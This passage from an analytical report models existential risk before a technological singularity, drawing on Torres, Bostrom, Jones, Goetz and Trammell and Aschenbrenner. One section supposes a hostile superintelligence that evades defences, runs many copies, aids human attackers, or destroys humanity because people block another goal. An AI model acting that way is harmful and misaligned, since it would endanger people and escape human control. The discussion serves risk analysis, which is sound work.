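p covers both the chance that someone tries and the chance that they succeed. The philosopher Torres, who has concentrated on the first, points out in *Agential Risks* (2016) that a world with many doomsday weapons and a peaceful population may be safer than a world with one such weapon and a warlike population. Torres then asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone on Earth had access to one.

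Anyone who wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else dead. Torres argues that this rules out most states and political terrorists, because they want to change the world and keep a place in it. That leaves five types of agent that might deliberately cause some kind of existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Rogue states are on the list mainly because one might impose a permanent tyranny. Torres found no notable religious group that combined suicide with the aim of killing everyone. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who died in 1997 killed only themselves. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to start a world war but expected its own followers to survive.

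More people would choose to cause a smaller catastrophe than a larger one. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four aims: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off a global war, and to cause extinction. p therefore depends on how much destruction is meant, and it should be considerably higher for the collapse Sotos has in mind than for extinction.

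The evidence on motive also suggests one reason p might rise with technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would want to exterminate humanity. At present, though, a lone individual would find this much harder than a group would. A group's members generally have to share the aim, and few ideologies can unite people around it. So the people who want to exterminate humanity mostly lack the means, because organisations that might acquire them rarely share that desire. A technology that let one person do the work of a team would remove this protection, even if no one became more malicious.

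Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm, at least in the near to medium term. They did not calculate this likelihood, but they based their judgement on actual groups and their failures, which Shovelain and Turchin leave out. Shovelain and Turchin's draft explicitly ignores motive and assumes that anyone with access to a dangerous tool has some small probability of misusing it.

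That assumption is more reasonable for accidents. Torres believes that far more people could cause a disaster by mistake than would cause one on purpose, and notes that even closely regulated government laboratories have had accidents. People with good intentions have accidents too, so the number of accidents should rise roughly with the number of people who handle dangerous material. But most mistakes would be small, and an accident can end civilisation only if somebody was already working with something that could do so.

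People's motives may also change. Torres expects environmental damage, social upheaval and rapid technological change to encourage apocalyptic movements. If so, the approach to a singularity would itself make some people more willing to cause a catastrophe. The argument relies mostly on individual cases, and it is easier to find movements that grew out of a crisis than to count the crises that produced none.

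### Actors who are not independent

Multiplying the chances of surviving each actor gives the overall chance of survival only if the actors behave independently. In practice, a war, a new ideology or a fault in a widely used tool could affect thousands of them at once. For a given average chance per actor, danger concentrated in such periods makes catastrophe less likely than danger spread evenly. Suppose that 10,000 actors each have an average chance of one in 100,000 of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they are independent, the hazard rate is 10% a year. Now suppose that they are harmless except during a crisis, which comes once a century on average and raises each actor's chance to one in a thousand for a year. The average chance per actor is the same, but catastrophe can happen only in crisis years, when it is almost certain, so the risk is about 1% a year.

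Uncertainty about P has a similar effect. With 3,000 actors and a P of one in a million, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 5%. If P is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is the same, but the chance of survival is just over 50%, because in half of the cases there is no danger. Sotos's method, which uses a single guess for P, makes doom nearly certain over a long enough period, but doom is much less certain when the calculation accounts for how little anyone knows about P.

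Actors who are not independent can also increase the risk. Shovelain and Turchin cite work by Turchin and two colleagues on several simultaneous artificial epidemics, none of which would be a global catastrophe alone. A formula that includes only the chance of a single actor ending civilisation gives this danger a probability of zero.

### Limits on growth

The number of actors cannot grow exponentially forever, and a limit well below the world's population would change the outcome. In the example with a two-year doubling time, suppose that licensing, cost or difficulty stops the number at 1,000. The hazard rate then rises for twenty years and stays at 1% a year. The total risk still passes 10% in year 28, only four years later than without the limit. But it does not reach 95% until about year 317, so the dangerous period lasts about three centuries instead of a decade.

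A constant risk of 1% a year still gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. But it is a state risk, which people have time to reduce, rather than a transition risk concentrated in a few years. The two cases are identical until the limit takes effect, so no one can tell from the early part of the curve which one lies ahead. An observer in year 18 who had seen nine doublings in a row could not tell that the tenth would be the last.

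The formula also leaves out changes in defence, since it treats defence as a constant part of p. If the number of attackers doubled every two years but better protection halved each attacker's chance of success over the same period, the hazard rate would stay flat.

### Smaller disasters as a brake

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that a smaller disaster might interrupt the curve. A disaster too small to kill everyone could still stop technological progress, and smaller disasters are more likely than larger ones. They cite an estimate by the author W. Wells that the smaller kind is two to three times as probable. If that ratio holds throughout, and if the first disaster of either kind ends the growth, the chance that the first one kills everyone is between a quarter and a third. The model then predicts a near-certain disaster of some sort, which people would probably survive, instead of near-certain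 extinction. The disaster would also come sooner. With a ratio of three to one, the combined hazard rate is four times as high, so the total risk of some disaster passes 10% near year 20 instead of year 24.

Halting progress does not remove the dangers that already exist. If a smaller disaster halts growth in year 24, about 4,000 actors already have the means to end civilisation. Unless the disaster takes those means away, the hazard rate stays at about 4% a year, and half of all civilisations in that position would be gone within about another seventeen years. The disaster lowers the risk only if it destroys the dangerous knowledge and equipment or frightens the survivors into controlling them. If the survivors rebuild the same technology without such controls, the growth begins again.

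Kallenborn and Ackerman describe ways in which a limited attack could make a later catastrophe more likely. A government might respond to an artificial epidemic by restricting research that would have helped against a worse natural one. It might spend so much on counterterrorism that it neglected other threats, or remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system to hunt down the attackers. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they are no more speculative than the idea that smaller disasters would act as a brake on larger ones. The ratio of two or three to one is also too uncertain to settle how much protection smaller disasters would offer.

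### A superintelligence as one more actor

Sotos's second paper applies his formula to a machine far more capable than people in almost every field. He argues that intelligence can do harm only through means such as weapons, laboratories or the power to communicate, to which humans already have access. A hostile superintelligence would therefore raise the number of actors able to end civilisation from N to N + 1. If it and each of 3,000 biologists have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, its arrival shortens the median lifetime of civilisation from 231 years by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the reduction is less than seven hours.

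The loss of median lifetime due to superintelligence is roughly inversely proportional to the square of N, the number of biologists. Sotos presents this as evidence that superintelligence matters little in a world with many dangerous people. But the machine adds the same yearly risk, one in a million, however many biologists there are. It takes less off the median lifetime when there are more biologists only because they have already shortened that lifetime.

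The result also depends on giving the machine the same probability of ending civilisation as a person. Sotos allows for different probabilities by counting a more dangerous actor as several ordinary ones. A superintelligence a hundred times as likely to end civilisation as a biologist counts as a hundred biologists, which still changes little. He then considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance each year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the world with 3,000 biologists cuts civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13 under his formula. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a more immediate and more probable prospect than a murderous machine, but his arithmetic does not support that claim about which will come first.

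His other argument is that total risk can't exceed 100%, so if humans already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within twenty years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. This is true, but 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation produce a risk of only about 6% over twenty years, so a superintelligence could still add up to about 94 percentage points.

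Treating a superintelligence as one more actor leaves out most of what makes people worry about it. Sotos mentions that it might invent new weapons, but sets this aside because the existing ones would be enough. But a machine that could get past defences that stop every human attacker would be much more likely to succeed with the same weapons. It might also run as many copies, whose decisions would not be independent, or help human attackers and so raise everyone else's P. A well-disposed superintelligence might instead protect people from all the other actors, and adding it to the list would then lower the total risk.

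A machine's motives could also differ from a human's. Torres's test excludes most human actors because extinction would kill them too, but a machine could outlive humanity. It also wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them. Torres thinks it more likely that a superintelligence would do so because they stood in the way of another goal. The psychological facts that keep p low for humans are therefore weak evidence about p for a machine.

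Sotos makes a stronger case about software well short of superintelligence. He calls a program a "savant" if it greatly exceeds human ability in one or a few fields, and argues that savants will reach dangerous fields before any general superintelligence does, since a superintelligence must by definition have their skills too. Savants let more people use an existing technology by reducing the expertise they need. In his example, savants that raised the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000 would cut the median lifetime from 231 years to 23, even if no machine had goals of its own.

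## If every new technology carries some risk, is catastrophe certain before a singularity?

Another way to estimate the danger is to count inventions, rather than assume the means of ending civilisation exist and count the people who could use them. If every new technology has the same small chance q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − q)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. At 0.1% each, a civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand technologies and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand. If a singularity produces an unlimited number of inventions in a limited time, catastrophe seems certain to come first. This conclusion requires that the number of inventions really is unlimited and that they do not become safer fast enough to leave some chance of survival.

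### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful or wise technology policy.

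Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a metal object and some glass were enough to make one. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, since other physicists would have had the same idea, and warning them would have meant telling them what to look for. Governments might have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but too many people would already have been able to destroy a city.

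Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make civilisation's devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

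Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, but it is far short of a planet-destroying event. He set the threshold this low because he wanted to know what would justify drastic countermeasures. He also defines a version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but does not argue for it. Someone could therefore accept the main hypothesis and still think extinction unlikely.

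Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Who would cause the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy | "Easy nukes" | A few people with extreme motives | Highly effective policing in every country |
| Destruction becomes rewarding | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful states with ordinary motives | Global governance |
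| Small harms add up | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people with ordinary motives | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | "Surprising strangelets" | Responsible people with bad luck | More caution from everyone who has the technology |

The danger from an easily made weapon depends on both the effort needed to make it and the damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that killed billions, only one such group would have to succeed, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

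The first-strike example doesn't depend on anyone having unusual motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had missiles on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so neither side could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each side would then have had a reason to attack for fear that the other was about to.

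"Strangelets" are pieces of a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, a process that would destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that an experiment has a negligible chance of starting this process, but Bostrom notes that the calculation could contain a mistake.

Bostrom says his hypothesis does not mean civilisation is doomed, because people could leave the semi-anarchic condition. He doubts that changing people's motives would be enough. Halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the danger from easy destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a black ball would need one such person to do its damage or many thousands. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the number of such people is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5% to 10% of that range.

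The more general remedies are very effective policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones, with software that alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that, at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He recognises that such a system could entrench a tyranny and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

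### Objections to the hypothesis

Much of the criticism concerns the remedies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes Bostrom's case for stronger governance. A comment on the essay replies that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. This is a fair reading of his wording, but Bostrom also argues that the surveillance might have to be in place before the discovery, when nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. People would then have to accept the drawbacks of surveillance because such a weapon might be possible, and the less likely that is, the weaker the case for surveillance.

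In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is steadily moving the world towards the "easy nukes" scenario, and he warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom does not claim to have shown such a trend. He calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Inventors often have some idea of what they will find, which the image of the urn leaves out. Bostrom admits this and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. People could then delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Ćirković (2025), in *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, proposes mapping possible technologies to locate the dangerous ones in advance. A good map would let people avoid black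 balls, but it would also show attackers where to look. Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people with apocalyptic motives.

The main limitation of the hypothesis for predicting catastrophe before a singularity is that it has no timetable. Suppose the urn contains a million balls, one of them black, and people draw 10,000 at random before a singularity. The hypothesis is true, but the chance of drawing the black ball in time is only 1%. A long run of harmless inventions can't refute the hypothesis, because the next invention could still be the black ball.

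### Invention as Russian roulette

Bostrom's hypothesis requires only one exceptionally dangerous invention, whereas the economist Charles Jones treats every invention as equally risky. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones asks how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can kill people as well as make them richer. His simplest model treats research as a game of Russian roulette, in which nearly every idea raises consumption but each has a small chance of causing a disaster. He asks whether people would ever choose to stop doing research.

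In a draft of the paper, Jones (2013) represents each generation by one person, who inherits enough knowledge to consume an amount c and decides whether to do research. Research succeeds with probability 1 − π and raises consumption by a fraction g. With probability π it kills the person, which counts as zero utility. For small g, research is worth the risk as long as:

g > v × π/(1 − π)

Here v is the value of the person's life divided by their consumption. The decision depends on how v changes as people become richer. Jones uses the utility function u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where ū is a constant and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. This gives:

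v = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is less than 1 and ū is zero, v never changes, so if one generation is willing to take the risk, its descendants will be equally willing. If γ is greater than 1 and ū is positive, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people grow richer. Eventually they have too much to lose, and they stop research. The same happens when γ equals 1, which makes the utility function ū + log c.

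Suppose research raises a generation's consumption by 50% and has a 1% chance of causing disaster. With γ = 1/2 and ū = 0, every generation takes the risk, and the chance of at least one disaster reaches 63% after a hundred generations. With γ = 2, and a first generation that values its life at five times its consumption, five generations do research and the sixth stops. By then people are 7.6 times as rich as at the start, and the total risk is about 5%. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because of how much people want to be richer.

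In the 2013 version, a disaster kills one generation, but the next is still born. An earlier draft with a slightly different model, Jones (2010), considers a disaster that ends everything. People in this model choose how fast the economy grows, and faster growth brings a higher risk of death. If γ is less than 1, the economy grows until catastrophe comes, "with probability one". If γ is 1 or more, growth slows to a halt, the risk disappears, and a civilisation that has survived until then lasts forever.

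Jones notes that many standard utility functions, including the logarithmic one, eventually favour safety. But in his model a single decision-maker can stop all research. In Bostrom's semi-anarchic world, if one country stopped, its rivals could carry on, so the total risk would depend on the people least willing to stop. Jones's model also leaves out research that makes life safer. In a fuller model that includes it, concern for safety slows consumption growth, for instance from 4% a year to 1%, but never ends it.

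Stopping research also leaves the state risk in place. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a civilisation that stays at a dangerous level of technology is certain to suffer a catastrophe in the long run. Stopping is therefore safe only if the technologies already in use are harmless or people can make them so.

### The same risk, more and more often

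In 2009 Phil Goetz, who writes about rationality and existential risk, combined a constant risk per event with accelerating change. He supposed that once a century someone in a conflict uses a technique with a three-in-a-million chance of eliminating life, a figure he took from an account of the first atomic bomb. If the pace stayed at one use per century, life would last about 33 million years on average (100/0.000003).

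Goetz then argued that if change accelerates, more important events happen in each calendar year. His 33 million years are therefore a measure of how many events occur, and the calendar time may be much shorter. If the pace doubles every D years, the same number of events takes T years, where:

(D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1) = 33 million

Goetz gave rounded answers of 2,000 years if the pace doubles every century and 40 years if it doubles every two years. The formula gives about 1,800 years and 47 years. At those points the cumulative risk has reached 1, so the chance that catastrophe has already happened is 63%.

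| Pace of events | Years until risk passes 10% | Years until risk passes 63% | Years until risk passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3.5 million | 33 million | 100 million |
| Doubles every century | 1,460 | 1,800 | 1,940 |
| Doubles every two years | 40 | 47 | 50 |

The two-year figure comes from Kurzweil, and Goetz did not recommend it. Goetz considered his own estimates conservative overall because he expected the risk to grow with population and technology.

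As with an exponentially growing number of dangerous actors, the size of the risk per event matters little here. Making every event a thousand times safer would delay catastrophe by only ten doublings, or twenty years at the fast pace. But the result depends heavily on the doublings continuing. By year 47 at the fast pace, dangerous events would be about 11.5 million times as frequent as at the start, so an event that could end all life on Earth would occur every four and a half minutes. Even if the pace doubled only once a century, there would be about six such events a day by the time the cumulative risk reached 63%. If the pace stopped rising after ten doublings, life could expect to last roughly another 33,000 years.

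A reader of Goetz's post made the same objection without the arithmetic, saying that exponential change can't continue forever, any more than rats can keep multiplying on a pile of grain. Goetz also gave no evidence that faster technological change leads to more frequent conflicts in which someone is willing to risk everything. Wars, for example, may not become twice as frequent when new computer chips arrive twice as often.

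### Would rational people take the risk?

Goetz also argued that people would be rational to accept these gambles. If the first atomic bomb had set fire to the atmosphere, each of its builders would have lost about thirty years of life. They would have lost just as much by being killed in the war, and the chance of that was far higher than three in a million. He argued more generally that someone who maximises expected utility should accept about a 1% chance of destroying the universe in return for a 1% gain in utility. Being more rational would therefore not make people safer, because each gamble would be worth taking even though a long series of them would eventually kill everyone.

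One reader replied that the builders presumably also cared what happened to their children and grandchildren. Goetz had claimed that even the most moral people do not count benefits to future people as part of their own utility, but he later changed his mind. Another reader argued that a rational person would think beyond the next decision and avoid staking everything, since it is almost always possible to stake less.

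Thinking ahead does not always prevent ruin, however, as Goetz showed with a card game. Half the cards in an endless deck double the player's utility for the rest of their life, a tenth kill the player, and the others do nothing. Each draw multiplies expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 and the chance of survival by 0.9. After fifty draws, expected utility is about 20 million times its original value, but the player has only a 0.5% chance of being alive. Someone who maximises expected utility would keep drawing. Goetz took this to suggest that maximising expected utility might not be the right aim.

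Jones's model suggests that catastrophe is not certain. The card game can keep doubling the player's utility only because utility has no upper limit. In Jones's model, utility does have a limit when γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a generation that values its life at five times its consumption already has five-sixths of the greatest utility that consumption can provide, so no amount of growth could raise its utility by more than 20%. At a hundred times consumption, the greatest possible gain is 1%, and the generation would refuse a 1% risk of death whatever it was offered. It might still accept a three-in-a-million risk, but it would eventually refuse that too as it became richer.

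Readers also disputed Goetz's pessimism about defence. He had said people would need a defence with a failure rate below one in a million. One reader correctly replied that a defence that failed a third of the time would cut the risk from three in a million to one in a million. But if events keep doubling, cutting the risk to a third offsets only 1.6 doublings, which is about three years at the fast pace.

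Others thought life would become harder to destroy once it spread to other stars. Goetz replied that the speed of light limits how fast people can escape, while nothing similar limits how fast dangerous events can multiply. But physical limits would also apply to the technologies and decisions that produce those events.

### When the risks add up to certainty

Jones and Goetz both assume that the risk per event stays the same. The mathematics below is standard, but the more general conditions and their examples were worked out for this report, except where Jones or Goetz is named.

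Suppose that successive technologies carry risks q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, each less than 1. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)… If there are infinitely many, this product is above zero only if q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + … has a finite sum. A constant risk above zero, however small, has an infinite sum, so the chance of surviving them all is zero. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each technology, the sum is 2% and the chance of survival is about 98%. The risk can also fall much more slowly. If it starts at 1% and each technology is 1% less risky than the last, the sum is 1 and the chance of surviving them all is about 37%.

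Catastrophe can be certain in the end even if the risk from each new technology shrinks towards zero. If the first technology has a risk of 1%, the second 1/2 of 1%, the third 1/3 of 1%, and so on, catastrophe is eventually certain because the sum of the risks grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that a civilisation would have an even chance of surviving about 10³⁰ technologies. It could therefore be very safe over any number of technologies that people could actually invent.

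We also can't be certain of catastrophe unless we are sure the danger exists. If there is a 30% chance that Bostrom's urn contains no black ball, the chance of never drawing one is at least 30%, even with infinitely many draws.

### A hazard rate that becomes infinite

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the corresponding condition for a hazard rate that varies continuously: survival is possible only if the area under its curve is finite. They have the distant future in mind, but the same condition applies to a finite-time singularity. Let t* be the date of the singularity, and suppose the hazard rate grows in proportion to (t* − t)^(−m). For any m above zero, the hazard rate becomes infinite at t*. But if m is less than 1, the spike is narrow enough that the area under the curve, which is the total risk, is still finite.

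Suppose that the singularity is 30 years away and the hazard rate is now 0.2% a year. With s years left, the hazard rate is 0.002 × (30/s)^m, and the cumulative risk from now until then is:

- H = 0.06 × ln(30/s) if m = 1
- H = 0.06/(1 − m) × [1 − (s/30)^(1−m)] for any other m

| m | Risk each time the remaining time halves | Chance of catastrophe by one year before | By one day before | By the singularity |
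|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 9% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 18% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | Doubles | 82% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

With m = 0.5, the hazard rate becomes infinite, but the civilisation still has an 89% chance of reaching the singularity. About four-fifths of the risk comes before the last year.

The case m = 1 combines Goetz's constant risk per event with a finite-time singularity. Suppose that technology doubles each time the remaining time halves, and that every doubling carries the same risk, about 4% in this example. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the hazard rate rises in proportion to 1/(t* − t). Infinitely many doublings would occur before the singularity, so the total chance of catastrophe is 100%.

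But only about 13 of those doublings happen before the last day. The chance of catastrophe reaches 50% two and a half hours before the singularity, and 95% only a fifth of a trillionth of a second before. No technology could double that fast, because each round of development takes time, as Ord pointed out. Catastrophe is therefore certain only in a mathematical limit that no physical process reaches.

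If growth instead settles into a steady exponential, with a fixed minimum time for each doubling, the danger continues past the predicted date, and the total risk depends on the number of doublings. At a 4% risk per doubling, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 17 doublings and 95% after about 72. If we measure technology by energy use, 72 doublings from today's level would require the output of about 240 million Suns. Other measures might double more times, but they too would probably reach limits.

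The exponent m depends on what causes the danger. If the danger comes from making new technologies, and each doubling of technology carries the same risk, then m = 1. If the hazard rate is instead proportional to the level of technology A, and A grows at a rate of kA^r, then m = 1/(r − 1). This gives m = 2 for r = 1.5, m = 1 for r = 2, and m = 0.5 for r = 3. With the same starting hazard and the same date for the singularity, a higher r therefore produces less total risk, because technology stays at a lower level until closer to the singularity.

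With m = 2, catastrophe is likely well before the singularity. The chance reaches 82% by a year before it, when technology, growing with r = 1.5, has doubled nearly ten times. If the starting hazard were ten times lower, the chance would still reach 82% about five weeks before the singularity. But the risk rises by about 41% with each doubling of technology, from about 2.5% for the first to 3.5% for the second and 5% for the third. This result requires each doubling to be more dangerous than the last and defences to fail to keep up, so a constant risk per doubling is not enough to produce it.

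## Could the danger peak and then fall?

Humanity can survive in the long run only if the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for such a fall. In their view, people gained the power to destroy themselves before they learned how to prevent it, but if they survive this stage they may be safe for a very long time. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, acceleration might raise the peak danger, or might only get people past it sooner.

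### Crossing a dangerous stretch faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with the simplest case, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A level may be dangerous because many people can engineer germs, or safer because people can also detect new diseases and make vaccines quickly. We can add up the cumulative risk, H, year by year, but we can also add it up level by level. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there, δ(A), multiplied by the time spent there, which depends on the speed Ȧ at which technology advances:

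H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through each level once, then moving faster shortens the time spent at every level and cannot raise the total risk. Suppose that a dangerous stretch of technology lasts 200 years and carries a risk of 0.1% a year. The chance of catastrophe is 18%. At double the speed, the stretch lasts 100 years and the chance is 9.5%. If danger grows with technology along the way, people living through the acceleration will see the yearly risk climb more steeply, and they may wrongly conclude that the total risk has gone up.

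If the total risk is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration can make survival possible. For example, let the hazard rate be 1% a year divided by A, with A starting at 1. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard falls too slowly to keep the total risk finite, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 7%. If A instead grows exponentially at 2% a year, the total risk is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is 61%.

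### Stopping before the peak

Stagnation is an extreme case of slowing down, and at any constant hazard rate above zero it eventually ends in catastrophe. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000 years. Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology does not help if people then develop the same technologies again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might drop, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

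A commenter in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might still be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Whether this is right depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose the hazard rate today is 0.01% a year, and continuing to develop technology means a 90% chance of catastrophe followed by permanent safety. A civilisation that stopped development would take about 23,000 years to accumulate the same risk, so anyone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years should want to stop. Someone who cares only about whether humanity lasts indefinitely should want to continue, since that gives a 10% chance and stagnation gives none. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

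### Why richer people might buy more safety

The argument about speed gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a policy choice, with this formula for the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

- A is the level of technology, measured by the consumption it makes possible.
- x is the share of that possible consumption that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky product or paying for systems that detect pandemics.
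- α measures how quickly danger grows with technology if x stays the same.
- β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces the danger.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so new technology is dangerous by default, and that β is greater than both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate if people consume everything they can. If they instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, and the hazard rate falls to 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2 of its old level.

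A planner who values both consumption and survival should give up consumption for safety until any further sacrifice would outweigh the safety it adds. In a poor society, people can spare little consumption and have little to look forward to, so the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, they miss a given share of their consumption less and have more to lose by dying. At some point the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first grows and then shrinks as countries develop.

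Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949 and assumes that technology grows by 2% a year. It sets α to 1, β to 2, and γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes, to 1.5. The hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. These numbers are illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β partly to give a hazard rate of 0.1% today and a peak about 25 years later.

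The hazard rate falls much more slowly than it rises. Before the peak, it grows by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. In the long run after the peak, it shrinks by (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) × 2% = 0.4% a year and takes about 173 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the total risk still to come therefore falls after the peak. People would also have to keep giving up a growing share of what they could consume. After two centuries at the long-run rate, the share they keep, x, would fall to about 9% of its value at the start of the decline, although actual consumption would still be growing.

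Survival in this model depends on γ being greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, but the area under that curve is infinite, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. If γ is less than 1, people's appetite for consumption never fades, and the hazard rate settles above zero. Faster growth can then shorten a civilisation's expected life, because the hazard rate reaches that level sooner.

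With γ above 1, acceleration lowers total risk by shortening the time at each level. It can also make people more careful in advance, because a richer future is worth more protection. But a modest acceleration reduces risk only slightly. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the simulated chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

### When invention itself is dangerous

All this assumes that the danger comes from technologies that already exist. If it comes from developing new ones, the hazard rate also depends on how fast they are developed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply their formula by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the yearly risk responds to the pace of development. The risk per step is then proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's roulette model, each step is equally risky at any pace, so speed has no effect on the total risk. Faster development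 makes each step safer if ζ is less than 1 and more dangerous if ζ is greater than 1. The added danger could arise, for instance, because people run many risky experiments at once and have no time to learn from the early ones.

A real civilisation probably faces both kinds of risk. For the 200-year stretch with a state risk of 0.1% a year, suppose that developing the new technologies at today's speed adds 0.05 to the cumulative risk.

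| Speed compared with today | State risk only | With a fixed risk per step (ζ = 1) | With a risk per step that grows with speed (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 36% | 35% |
| Same | 18% | 22% | 22% |
| Double | 9.5% | 14% | 18% |
| Four times | 5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| Ten times | 2% | 7% | 41% |

In the last column, doubling the speed is safest, and going four times as fast is no safer than staying at today's pace. As a singularity approaches, speed keeps rising, which corresponds to moving down the table. State risk then matters less and less, and whether the total risk is low or high depends on ζ, which nobody has measured.

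Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the abstract of a newer version of their paper (December 2025) that the rate of growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage from that version in which they concede that this rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. 2PM nevertheless concludes that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. The passage does not support that, because although it implies that zero growth is never safest in the long run if any state risk remains, it also implies that any pace above the safest one is too fast.

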